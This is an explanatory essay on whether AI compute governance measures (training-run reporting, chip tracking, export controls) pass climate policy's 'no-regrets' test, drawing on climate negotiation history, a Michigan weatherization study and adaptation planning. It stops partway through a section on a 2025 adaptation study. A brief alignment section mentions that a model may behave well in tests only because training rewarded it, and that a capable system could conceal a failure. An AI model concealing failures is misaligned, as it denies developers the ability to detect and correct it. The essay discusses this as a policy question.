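# The no-regrets test from climate policy, applied to the governance of AI computing power

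## AI computing power and the three measures under test

Modern AI systems learn through a very large number of simple calculations, which developers run over huge amounts of text, images or other data on chips made for the purpose. "Compute" is the field's word for this computing power and the chips that supply it. Since 2022 governments have begun to use compute to govern AI as a whole. They have asked developers to report large training runs and restricted which countries may buy the best chips. Policy researchers have also proposed ways to find out where chips end up after a sale. Much of the argument for such measures rests on the fear that advanced AI will prove dangerous. Nobody knows whether it will, and the measures impose burdens either way.

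### Chips and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at the same time. AI chips grew out of graphics processing units (GPUs), which were designed to draw images on screens. Around 2010 to 2012, researchers began using GPUs to train neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI. The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and other chips are still compared with it. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows the industry, converts other chips into "H100-equivalents" based on their rated speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents by May 2026.

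AI developers need chips both to train models and to run them. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes perhaps a few dozen chips per copy, but a popular product needs many copies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and training on one side and serving users on the other. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, so a rule about compute can apply to the developer, the cloud company, or both.

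The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic steps in it. One step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the organisation's methods, gives the formula:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is typically 30 to 50 per cent in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

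Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), supplies the numbers for a real case. Meta trained the largest of these models on up to 16,384 H100s, and each chip managed about 400 trillion operations a second, or 41 per cent of its peak. Together the chips performed about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, which makes about 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP a day, and after 67 days the total reaches 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the training budget that Meta reports. (The 67 days come from the arithmetic. The real run must have taken longer, since Meta used half as many chips for one stage and logged 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs alone.)

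That total is nearly four times the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold above which the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers, yet Llama 3 is no longer a large model by leading companies' standards. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, thirteen times as much as Llama 3. It also finds that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

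### Why compute attracts regulators

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and seventeen colleagues from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities make a detailed case for governing AI through its hardware. They first note that the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every six months. Developers kept paying for more because the results kept improving. Researchers have also found regularities, known as scaling laws, that predict how far a model's error on its training task will fall as compute, data and model size rise. An authority that knows who has a great deal of compute therefore knows roughly who could build the most capable systems.

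Their second claim is that governments could in practice monitor and restrict compute, which they could hardly do with the data, algorithms or skilled people that AI also needs. One reason is that compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and sits in an industrial building with heavy cooling and its own power supply. The leading clusters are now larger, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes machines with more than 100,000 chips and hardware costs in the billions of dollars. An authority that finds such a building still needs information from the operator to learn what the chips are computing.

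Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do a second. Published algorithms are harder to restrict because people can copy them at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Compute is also quantifiable, unlike talent, which nobody has a good way to count. Officials can count chips and read their speeds from a specification sheet.

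The supply chain makes all of this easier, because a government with influence over a handful of firms has influence over most of the world's advanced AI chips. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory that sits beside the processor, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reported that all three had effectively sold out.

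*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that policy debates wrongly move from the claim that compute is a bottleneck for leading research to the claim that compute measures how readily someone could turn AI into a weapon. It says that policymakers still rely on compute partly because it suits the thresholds and shipment licences that export agencies already use. The objection has some force, since a quantity can be easy to count and still be a poor guide to harm.

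Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, so a fixed compute threshold gradually misses more of the models its drafters would have wanted to cover. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) responds that whoever has more compute will very probably stay ahead, and that rules need only govern the most capable systems at any given time. This works if the danger comes from those systems. It works less well for a danger that appears at a fixed level of capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, because the compute needed to reach that level keeps falling.

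Sastry and colleagues concede much of this. They name small, specialised models with dangerous abilities as a gap in any compute-based scheme, and they list threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power among the risks of such schemes. They also say they disagree widely among themselves about which of their policy ideas, if any, would be desirable. They show fairly well that governments can use compute to govern AI, but they leave largely open whether the benefits of any particular measure would outweigh its drawbacks.

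### Reporting, tracking and export controls

Compute reporting requires AI developers, or the companies that own large computing clusters, to tell a public authority when a training run or a cluster passes a certain size. The EU has such a threshold. A 2023 US executive order also set one, but the next administration revoked the order. Authorities need this information because they cannot apply safety rules to a system, or prepare for its effects, without knowing that someone is building it.

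Chip tracking means recording or verifying where AI chips are after they are sold. Sellers and owners might enter each chip in a registry or file regular reports, or the chip might send a signal that lets an authority check its location. The main purpose is to catch diversion, the movement of legally sold chips to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them.

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries and companies. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China in this way since October 2022. In November 2026, it extended the controls to chips for foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The stated aim is to keep advanced computing from particular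 foreign actors, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also describes export controls as one of the few tools that could prevent a dangerous build-up of chips.

In practice the measures depend on one another. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls assume someone can check who is using a chip after the sale, but do not provide a way to do it. Tracking could provide one. Reporting has a similar gap, since the EU and US schemes relied on companies' own figures with no independent technical check. The American rule of November 2026 combines licensing with reporting. It requires licences for shipments to five countries, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt and must send in monthly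 reports instead. These links make it harder to judge any one measure separately. For example, if the only reason to track chips is to enforce an export control, tracking can be worth no more than the control.

### How hard AI will be to make safe

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train a model until it does well on the examples and tests they give it, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so they have to infer what it has learned from how it behaves. Good behaviour in a test might mean that the model has the intended aims, or only that training rewarded good behaviour in tests.

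Views on the difficulty of aligning AI vary enormously. *How difficult is AI alignment* sets out a scale that starts with "alignment by default", where the remaining dangers are human misuse and recklessness. Somewhat further along, developers succeed if they diligently gather human feedback across a wide range of situations. At the far end, alignment is impossible even in theory.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, compares the easier cases of alignment to the steam engine and a much harder one to the Apollo programme. He expects developers to cope with problems they can detect and evaluate. He regards current models as fairly well aligned, but thinks little evidence so far rules out the Apollo case. A reader disagreed in a reply, arguing that today's models are themselves evidence about the difficult part, since they show that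 intelligence need not look like ruthless optimisation.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks alignment is much easier than people had feared, because developers can survive repeated failures and learn from each one. He assumes that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models are expensive to build and progress has been smooth. Most of the disagreement depends on this assumption. The good behaviour of present models is real reassurance if failures appear early and stay small enough for developers to correct, but it would prove little if a capable system could conceal a failure or if the first serious one were beyond repair. Experiments on today's models cannot settle the matter, because it concerns systems that do not exist yet.

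### Worth having either way?

In climate policy, a "no-regrets" measure is one worth having whether or not the feared change arrives. To pass the same test, compute reporting, chip tracking and export controls must be worth having even if AI proves easy to make safe, as optimists expect.

A no-regrets measure appeals to a government because it is worth taking whether alignment is easy or hard, so the government doesn't have to decide first which is true. What a government should do about AI in general depends heavily on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. *Understanding how hard alignment is* argues, for instance, that if alignment were easy, and everyone knew the chance of success was above 95 per cent, there would be a strong case for continuing present attempts to build human-level AI. That case weakens as the expected difficulty rises.

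Supporters of compute rules often defend them as useful whether or not AI proves dangerous, and some of their arguments support that claim. Knowing who is building large AI systems would help an authority follow an important industry even if every system were harmless. Other arguments depend on the danger being real, such as the argument that export controls can stop a dangerous build-up of chips. An advocate who uses both kinds of argument for the same measure without separating them can make it look like a safer choice than it is.

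Opponents point to the burdens, which begin at once whatever AI turns out to be like. Under the American rule of November 2026, exporters have to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. National Law Review adds that chips already installed abroad can require new authorisation if the operator starts to use them for different customers. This takes work, and some buyers will go without chips. These burdens don't make the rules a mistake, but defenders who call them "useful either way" have to show that the benefits outweigh the burdens. They have to show this separately for each measure, since filing a report on a training run is a very different burden from losing an export market.

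## How "no regrets" entered climate policy

Around 1990, governments were preparing to negotiate a treaty on greenhouse gases. Most climate scientists by then thought the danger serious enough to justify action, but they could not say how fast the planet would warm or how much harm the warming would do. Cutting emissions, however, could cost money immediately. The US government, under President George H. W. Bush, decided to take the steps that were worth taking regardless of who was right about the science.

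### The American position in the treaty talks

Bush's Secretary of State, James Baker, set out the idea on 30 January 1989, ten days after the inauguration, in a speech to a working group of the new Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. He said the world probably could not wait for every uncertainty to be resolved before acting, the Los Angeles Times reported in *40-Nation Environmental Panel* (1989). But he wanted the first steps to be justified on grounds other than climate change. His examples were energy efficiency, reforestation and cuts in CFCs, industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer and also trap heat. Energy efficiency was the model case, because it would also make the United States less dependent on foreign oil.

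At the same meeting, Bert Bolin, the Swedish scientist who chaired the IPCC, said that efficiency was critically important but would not be enough, since fossil fuels supplied 80 to 85 per cent of the world's energy and their use was still growing. A government that takes only the steps it would want anyway can do much less than the danger requires.

Bush repeated Baker's argument to the IPCC in February 1990. He listed steps that "make sense on their own merits", including new energy technology and a plan to plant a billion trees a year (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). He said officials expected large energy savings by 2000, which he called "quite a return on investment". Some European governments had already set firm limits on their carbon dioxide emissions, and American environmental groups wanted the United States to do the same. Daniel Becker of the Sierra Club told the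 Los Angeles Times that the administration cared more about polluters' profits than about global warming (*Bush Ties Action on Environment to Economics*).

The treaty talks opened in Washington a year later. Hecht and Tirpak's *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* (1995), a history by two US Environmental Protection Agency officials, describes how the European Community pressed for "targets and timetables", meaning fixed cuts in emissions by fixed dates. The United States refused and based its position on three principles. The first was that governments should follow a "no regrets" policy, choosing programmes that are "useful in their own right". The second, which the Americans called the comprehensive approach, was that governments should count all greenhouse gases together, along with the forests and other sinks that absorb them. The third was that any targets should be voluntary.

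C. Boyden Gray, the White House Counsel, defended this position in public. In 1990 he gave IPCC delegates a seminar on the comprehensive approach. *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy* (1991), which he wrote with Rivkin for *Foreign Policy*, set out the administration's proposals for international environmental policy. By then "no regrets" had become a name for a whole programme as well as a way of choosing between measures.

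Hecht and Tirpak attribute much of the American refusal to disagreement about costs. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that a switch to cleaner energy could cost between $800 billion and $3.6 trillion by 2100. In February 1991, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment argued that the country could cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 29 to 33 per cent within 25 years at minimum cost. Bush's closest economic advisers also doubted the science and distrusted the Europeans' motives. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government documents, says growing business opposition also led the administration to back away from its early ambition to lead on climate.

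By April 1992, US government analysts had calculated that existing programmes would bring emissions in 2000 to within 1.5 to 6 per cent of the level the Europeans wanted. The White House still would not sign a binding target, because it feared that faster growth or a change in fuel prices could push emissions up and force the country into policies with unforeseen costs. The treaty that 154 nations signed in Rio de Janeiro that June aimed to return emissions to 1990 levels by the end of the century, but did not oblige any country to do so.

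In a newspaper column, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1990) called the Bush position "Do Nothing" and said that it sided with extremists who doubted that the greenhouse effect existed. Yet she accepted the principle behind "no regrets". Every policy that cuts greenhouse pollution, she wrote, "is worth doing even if there is no greenhouse effect". Her list included solar power, an end to deforestation and slower population growth. She and the White House agreed that a measure should be worth taking regardless of its effect on the climate, but she thought that far more measures met that test.

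People with very different programmes could therefore use the same label. When President Clinton adopted a target for emissions, the Reason Foundation's *Global Warming* recommended a "no-regrets" strategy instead. *Greenhouse Policy Without Regrets* (Adler, Crews and colleagues, 2000) made a free-market case under the same name. According to a passage on the blog MasterResource, the core of that case is that governments should remove the interventions that discourage cleaner technology, because this would help the economy even if climate change were no threat. Readers need a definition and some figures, not just the label, to tell whether a measure would pay for itself.

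### The IPCC's definition of 2001

The glossary of the IPCC's 2001 *Working Group III* report, on cutting emissions, defines a no-regrets policy as one that "would generate net social benefits whether or not there is climate change". The policy's benefits, such as lower energy bills and cleaner local air, must equal or exceed its costs to society, without counting the benefits of avoided climate change.

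Leaving out climate benefits can change whether a measure passes the test. Suppose, with invented figures, that insulating a building costs $1,000. Over its life the insulation saves $800 of fuel and spares the neighbours $250 of harm from smoke. The benefits come to $1,050, so the insulation passes. If it saves only $600 of fuel, the benefits come to $850 and it fails. Counting another $400 of prevented climate damage would bring the total to $1,250. That may be an excellent reason to insulate the building, but the test excludes it because a no-regrets measure has to be acceptable to people who don't believe in the damage.

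A measure also fails the IPCC's test if it has any net cost, however small. Hecht and Tirpak report that a 1991 National Academy of Sciences study found that the United States could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 10 to 40 per cent "at low costs". In a letter that the Cato Institute printed, a critic of the administration described the same cuts as having "no net cost".

"Costs to society" means the sum of everybody's gains and losses, so a measure can pass the test and still leave some people worse off. Meadows expected the owners of coal and oil deposits to lose under her policies and proposed a scheme to compensate them. Such losses alone do not show that a measure fails the test, though the losers have an obvious reason to fight it.

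*No Regrets Options*, a section of the IPCC's 2001 report, mentions a broader definition, under which a no-regrets policy must also leave room for better choices later. A measure that locked a country into a poor technology could then fail the test even if it paid for itself today. The IPCC noted that researchers on emission cuts had not taken up this definition. It also noted that most cost studies had left out some of the side effects and some of the cost of putting a policy into practice. Leaving out implementation costs makes a measure look cheaper than it is.

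### Where free savings could come from

According to the IPCC, a measure can have a negative net cost only if markets or institutions are working badly. Worthwhile investments can go unmade when people lack information, prices are misleading, or firms face too little competition. Poor regulation, unclear property rights, badly designed taxes and limited access to finance can have the same effect.

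A no-regrets option requires such a failure, but the failure alone is not enough. A government must also find and adopt a policy that corrects it without costing more than it gains. For example, households might overlook good insulation because they know too little about it, but if informing them costs more than the insulation saves, there is no net saving.

The *Market efficiency* section of the IPCC's next report (2007) added two sources. One is co-benefits, which are gains beyond the policy's main purpose, such as cleaner local air from burning less coal. The IPCC wrote that these could sometimes be as large as the cost of the measure, but that estimates were difficult to make and varied widely. The other is the "double dividend", in which a government uses the revenue from a carbon tax to reduce other taxes that discourage work or investment. In some circumstances, the gain from those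 tax cuts might exceed the cost of reducing emissions.

Critics of the double dividend object that a government should get rid of harmful taxes anyway, so the gain does not count as a benefit of climate policy. Whether it counts depends on what the government would have done without the carbon tax. The carbon tax gets no credit if the government would have cut the harmful tax regardless, though crediting it seems fair if the harmful tax would otherwise have stayed in place for another twenty years. The same question comes up whenever someone defends a measure by a benefit that a simpler measure could have delivered alone.

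### The dispute over unused savings

Sceptics asked why, if these measures pay for themselves, households and firms had not already adopted them. Engineers kept finding insulation, boilers and lighting that would apparently repay their cost but that people still did not buy. Economists call this the energy efficiency gap.

The IPCC traced much of the dispute to an assumption about the baseline, the economy as it would be without the policy. "Bottom-up" studies look at actual equipment and practices, sector by sector. They usually assume that the economy wastes energy in the baseline, so a good policy can both cut emissions and save money. "Top-down" studies assume that the economy already uses its resources efficiently, so any cut in emissions means giving up something else. They therefore cannot find a no-regrets measure, whereas bottom-up studies can because they assume there is waste to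 remove.

The treaty talks had shown the same split. According to Hecht and Tirpak, most European analyses used simple models that found substantial savings from efficient technology, while studies of the whole economy had much more influence on American policy makers. Each side's figures partly reflected how it had set up its calculations.

Those who believe in the gap attribute it to the failures on the IPCC's list and a few others. Split incentives are a common example. A landlord would have to pay for the insulation, but the tenant pays the heating bill, so neither has a reason to act. Some households cannot borrow the money. Others pay little attention to their energy use or give too much weight to upfront costs. On this view, the savings are real, and a well-designed policy could achieve them.

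The sceptics reply that the calculations leave out drawbacks, such as having to choose a contractor, fill in forms and put up with the work. A household that turns down an apparently profitable investment may have noticed drawbacks that the engineer did not. A simpler possibility is that the equipment saves less energy than engineers predict, in which case the household is right to refuse and a policy has little to correct. More argument about why people behave as they do cannot settle how much energy the equipment saves, so someone has to install it and read the meters.

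### Predicted and measured savings in Michigan

Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, did that on a large scale. They studied the Weatherization Assistance Program, through which the US government insulates and repairs the homes of low-income families for free. The programme had reached more than 7 million households since 1976. Before any work starts, an auditor inspects the home and uses a computer model to predict how much energy each improvement would save. The programme pays only for improvements whose predicted savings on energy bills at least cover the cost. Every improvement it funds has therefore passed something very close to a no-regrets test on paper.

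Families who apply to the programme may differ from families who don't, so the researchers could not just compare homes in the programme with other homes. They also could not turn eligible families away. Instead, they randomly chose about a quarter of roughly 30,000 Michigan households that probably qualified, and encouraged them to apply. A firm experienced in door-to-door campaigns made almost 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls, and helped people with the paperwork. The other households could still apply on their own.

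Even with all this help, only about 6 per cent of the encouraged households had the work done, compared with less than 1 per cent of the others. That difference was still large enough to estimate the savings. Households had been assigned to the two groups at random, so any difference in average energy use must come from the extra homes that received the work. If the encouraged group used 1 per cent less energy on average, and the share of its homes that had been through the programme was 5 percentage points higher, then those extra homes must have saved about 20 per cent on average.

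Fowlie and colleagues found a saving of 20 per cent, which would help a poor family in a Michigan winter but is far below the prediction. The table gives their figures for the households that took part because of the encouragement. The returns assume that the improvements last 16 years.

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved per year (million British thermal units) | 56 | 17 |
| Value of lifetime savings, discounted at 3% a year | $9,810 | $2,920 |
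| Annual return, counting household benefits only | 11.9% | −2.3% |
| Annual return to society, counting lower emissions | 3.1% | −7.8% |

The improvements cost $4,585 per home on average. At a discount rate of 6 per cent, the researchers' central estimate of the savings is $2,349, about half the cost. Even with their most favourable combination of a low discount rate and a long life for the improvements, the savings are 76 per cent of the cost.

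In the last row of the table, the return falls when the calculation counts the benefits to society, because part of a household's energy bill pays for pipes and power lines. When one household uses less energy, the energy company still has to pay for these and recovers the money from other customers, so society saves only the cost of the energy itself. The programme fails even though the calculation also credits it with $38 for every ton of carbon dioxide it avoids, a benefit that the IPCC's test would exclude.

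One possible explanation is that families kept their better-insulated homes warmer because heating them was cheaper, which economists call the rebound effect. The researchers sent surveyors to measure indoor temperatures and read thermostats on cold days. The better-insulated homes were perhaps half a degree Fahrenheit warmer, a difference that could easily be chance, and their thermostats were set slightly lower. The researchers calculated that even a ten-degree rise would have been worth less than $30 a year to the household.

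They think the computer model is the most likely cause. It overestimated the homes' gas use before the work by more than 25 per cent, probably because it treated the buildings as leakier than they were. They also note that contractors in this industry face no penalty when promised savings fail to appear. If nobody reads the meters afterwards, a model's errors can go uncorrected for years.

There were also hidden costs, which the $4,585 does not include. Applicants had to produce utility bills, proof of earnings, social security cards and the deeds to the house, and could then wait more than a year. The encouragement campaign cost over $1,000 for each home it brought into the programme.

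The 20 per cent figure is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about 4 to about 36 per cent. Even savings of 36 per cent would be only some 30 million British thermal units a year, well short of the 56 million that the model predicted. The homes also belonged to low-income families in one state, and the work took place during a rush to spend government stimulus money. But a second analysis, which compared applicants who had received the work with applicants who had not, found even smaller savings, of 8 to 10 per cent. The gap also grew as the research went on. Predicted savings were about 2.5 times the actual ones in the first version, which Fowlie and colleagues circulated in 2015, and more than three times in the 2018 version.

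Studies elsewhere have found similar results. Fowlie and colleagues cite a 2017 study of a Wisconsin household programme, not restricted to the poor, in which measured gas savings were 29 per cent of the prediction. They also cite disappointing results from building codes in California and appliance replacement in Mexico. These findings don't rule out free savings, but they do show that engineers' predictions are weak evidence for them, at least in people's homes.

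The argument then moved to co-benefits. Evaluators for the US Department of Energy claimed that the typical home improvement under the programme provided a benefit of nearly $5,000 by preventing early deaths. If so, the health benefit alone would cover the cost of the work, and the programme would easily pass the test. Fowlie and colleagues found that the claim rested on a survey question about whether anyone in the household had needed medical attention because the home was too cold or too hot. The evaluators had used a chain of assumptions to estimate deaths from the answers. They had also left out the harm from higher levels of radon and formaldehyde, which other researchers had measured in the improved homes. Because indoor temperatures had barely changed, Fowlie and colleagues saw little reason to expect a large health benefit.

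So the verdict on a programme that had run for decades could depend on a single doubtful estimate of a side benefit. Any no-regrets claim has this weakness, because the test ignores the danger that prompted the measure. The ordinary benefits have to cover the whole cost, and overestimating them can turn a fail into a pass. A government that justifies a chip registry by its expected benefits to routine trade enforcement is making the same kind of prediction as the auditors in Michigan. It should decide in advance how it will measure those benefits, and later check whether they appeared.

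## What "low regrets" means in climate adaptation

The treaty talks of the early 1990s were about mitigation, or cutting greenhouse gas emissions so that the climate changes less. Adaptation means adjusting to a place's current or future climate, for instance by storing water for dry years or moving houses off a flood plain. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so the benefits of mitigation spread across the world, and they take decades to arrive. A flood warning helps the people beside one river the next time it rises.

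Adaptation planners borrowed "no regrets" from the mitigation debate and added a second phrase, "low regrets", which different organisations use in different senses.

### Known floods and uncertain forecasts

An engineer sizing a city's storm drains needs to know how hard it will rain there in forty years. In *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008), the economist Stéphane Hallegatte warns that no single climate model can predict this and that good enough information will probably not come soon. The drains therefore have to cope with a wide range of possible climates, which makes them harder to design and more expensive.

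A wrong guess about the future climate costs money in either direction. Hallegatte (2010) uses the example of Paris. If the city prepares early for a much hotter climate that never comes, it loses the investment. If it waits and the heat comes, residents face discomfort and higher energy bills, and the city has to refit its buildings at great expense.

Planners know much more about current weather than about the future climate. River gauges and damage records show roughly how often a town floods and what each flood costs. If a measure would prevent more damage than it costs at that rate of flooding, planners can justify it without a climate forecast.

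Such measures exist because many places are poorly protected even against their present climate. This shortfall is called the adaptation deficit, the gap between how well a place copes with today's climate and how well it would cope if it had made every protective investment already worth making. *Ecosystem based Adaptation* (2014), a paper from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), links the World Bank's no-regrets approach to closing this gap in places where underinvestment has left people vulnerable.

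The deficit explains why a measure can be worth its cost under very different futures. In a town without flood warnings, a warning system starts to repay its cost at the next ordinary flood, and it repays more if floods get worse. A town with no deficit already has all the protection its present climate justifies, so more protection is worth buying only if the danger grows. IUCN reports a typical case from the slopes of Mount Elgon in Uganda, where farmers used to lose crops to drought. After a project improved irrigation and protected their water sources, they had water even in the dry season.

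As with free energy savings, a sceptic can ask why nobody has made these investments already. IUCN answers that communities lack money, technology or information, or that laws and institutions stand in the way. In *Climate adaptation*, a guide for British planners, Willows and Connell (2003) say the analysis should include the cost of overcoming such barriers.

The IPCC's 2001 test for mitigation left out all climate benefits, but a planner testing a flood measure may count the reduction in damage from any flood that would happen in today's climate. A measure can therefore target the harm feared from climate change and still pass, because some of that harm is already happening. For a rule about AI chips, the equivalent of today's floods would be a problem that governments already have, whatever later AI systems turn out to be like.

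### Definitions that disagree

Willows and Connell wrote for the UK Climate Impacts Programme (UKCIP), which helped organisations plan for a changing climate. They call an option "no regret" if it is justified in every plausible future, including one without man-made climate change. Their example is an option whose immediate economic and environmental benefits exceed its cost and which stays worthwhile however the climate changes. IUCN uses almost the same wording as the World Bank's definition and credits it to a 2006 source, so the "World Bank definition" is at least three years older than the source usually credited. *Addressing Human Vulnerability to Climate Change* (2009), a World Bank journal article, makes the role of costs clearer by requiring "net social benefits" in all future scenarios.

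The UN's environment and development programmes (UNEP and UNDP) and IUCN adopted a looser working definition for a project in mountain regions. It covers measures that "do not worsen vulnerabilities to climate change" or that help people adapt, and measures that always benefit livelihoods and ecosystems. It does not mention cost, so taken literally it would include an extremely expensive scheme with a tiny benefit. IUCN concedes that most organisations in the field either skip cost-benefit analysis of their no-regret options or give it too little attention.

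The IPCC's 2014 report on adaptation used "low regrets" for policies with net benefits under the current climate and across a range of future ones. Willows and Connell, writing for UKCIP, instead call an option "low regret" if it costs very little and could bring large benefits if the climate changes. The benefits of such an option therefore need not exceed its costs in every plausible scenario, according to Coastal Wiki, a reference site on coastal management.

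Suppose, with invented figures, that a mountain district can plant trees on a steep slope for $10,000. The trees would help farms and wildlife somewhat in any climate. In today's climate, this benefit and the reduced landslide damage would together be worth $6,000 over the trees' life. In a much wetter climate, the trees would prevent $60,000 of landslide damage over their life.

| Definition | Futures it covers | What the measure must do | The trees |
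|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, "no-regret" | All plausible ones, including no man-made change | Be justified | Fail |
| UNEP, UNDP and IUCN, "no-regret" | Any change in the climate | Help livelihoods and ecosystems | Pass |
| IPCC (2014), "low regrets" | Today's climate and a range of later ones | Bring net benefits | Fail |
| UKCIP, "low regret" | Uncertain future change | Cost very little and possibly gain a lot | Pass |

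If the climate stays as it is, the district loses $4,000. The trees would therefore fail the World Bank's and the IPCC's definitions, while UKCIP would accept the $4,000 loss for a chance of gaining $50,000. The IPCC's "low regrets" is much closer to the World Bank's "no-regret" than to UKCIP's "low regret". It is a little weaker than the World Bank's term, since "a range" of futures need not include all the plausible ones. An official who hears that a measure is "low regrets" can't tell whether it pays for itself today without knowing which definition applies.

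Willows and Connell also use "no regret" in a stricter sense from decision theory, for an option that beats every alternative in every scenario. No option in their worked example meets this definition.

In its 2022 report, the IPCC treated these options as one kind of robust strategy, meaning one that performs acceptably across many futures. *Decision-Making Options for Managing Risk*, a chapter of that report by New, Reckien and colleagues, says with only medium confidence that looking for "no regrets" options is a useful starting point when experts cannot agree on how likely each future is. It also recommends that sectors such as water and farming agree on "low regrets" options together and avoid choices that close off later ones.

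### When no measure passes

Willows and Connell warn that no-regret options will be unavailable in many circumstances. *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* lists such options as the first of five strategies, and the other four limit the damage from a wrong forecast.

One strategy is to prefer choices that a government can reverse. Hallegatte gives the example of stricter land-use plans. A council that forbids building on a flood plain can lift the ban in twenty years if the floods haven't worsened. If it had allowed a suburb there and the floods did worsen, it would find the suburb very hard to remove. While the ban lasts, though, people go without homes they would have liked to build.

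Planners can also buy a cheap safety margin. Hallegatte gives the example of Copenhagen's drainage. A wider pipe costs little extra while the trench is open, but replacing a pipe that turns out too narrow means digging up the street again. This is a clear example of what UKCIP calls "low regret", since the extra width may never be useful.

One of the remaining two strategies is "soft" adaptation, which relies on institutions, finance and long-term planning instead of construction. The other is to make shorter-lived investments, since a building that will last thirty years only has to suit the climate of those thirty years. Hallegatte applies this idea to housing in hurricane-prone areas, but marks it with a question mark. His doubt is justified, because he also lists better building standards as a no-regret measure, and a cheap, short-lived house may not survive today's hurricanes.

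### Warnings, leaks and sea walls

Whether an adaptation measure is no-regret depends much more on the place than on the type of measure, although guides to adaptation often call whole categories no-regret. Three cases with invented figures illustrate this.

Suppose that a river does $10 million of damage in an average year and that a warning system would cost $1 million a year. With a day's notice, people can move vehicles, livestock and stock from shops, and so avoid a fifth of the damage. The system saves $2 million a year and passes. If floods become twice as damaging, it saves $4 million. If they become half as damaging, it only breaks even, and with any further decline it loses money. The system is no-regrets, then, only if a fall of more than half is not among the plausible futures. (The calculation leaves out lives saved, which would make the case stronger.)

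The result depends just as much on whether people act. If distrust or poor communication cut the avoided damage from a fifth to a twentieth, the system would save only $500,000 a year and fail the test in today's climate. A project in four districts of Bangladesh therefore set up kiosks and display boards for farmers, along with warnings of flash floods, thunderstorms and droughts. The World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organisation, studied this project and many others. It reports an average forecast return of nearly 36 per cent on investments in disaster risk management, which includes warning systems.

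The case for leak repair depends even less on a climate forecast. A water company has already paid to treat and pump the water that escapes from its pipes. If that costs 50 cents per cubic metre and a repair costs 30 cents per cubic metre saved, the company gains 20 cents whether the future is wet or dry. A drought makes the saved water more valuable. But a sensible company repairs the cheapest leaks first, so fixing leaks is a no-regrets policy only until the next repair costs more than 50 cents per cubic metre saved.

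Repairs can also help by letting the company put off a new reservoir. Willows and Connell say that reducing demand for water can buy time in this way, and that measures which buy time are often no-regret or low-regret. The value of the delay depends on whether better forecasts arrive before the company has to decide.

A sea wall usually fails the low-regrets test. Suppose a wall costs $100 million and would prevent $20 million of storm damage over its life at today's sea level, or $300 million if the sea rises a great deal. The town would lose $80 million in the first case and gain $200 million in the second. Building the wall may still be the right decision, but the town needs a forecast to justify it. A wall can pass the test in a place with a large adaptation deficit. If ordinary storms would already do $150 million of preventable damage over the wall's life, it is worth building even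 if the sea doesn't rise.

Even the $200 million is doubtful. New and colleagues single out coastal infrastructure as having a particularly high risk of harming nature and people's safety over time. A wall can starve a marsh that used to absorb waves. It can also encourage people to build behind it. If a storm then overtops the wall, it destroys more than it would have on an empty shore, leaving the town worse off in the future it built the wall for.

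### The World Resources Institute's 2025 study

Development banks have a practical interest in how much of the benefit from adaptation depends on disasters happening. In *Strengthening the Investment Case for Climate Adaptation* (2025), WRI tried to measure this share across 320 investments costing a total of $133 billion in 12 countries, including Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Brazil and China. Development banks and climate funds approved the projects between 2014 and 2024, in agriculture, health, water and infrastructure.

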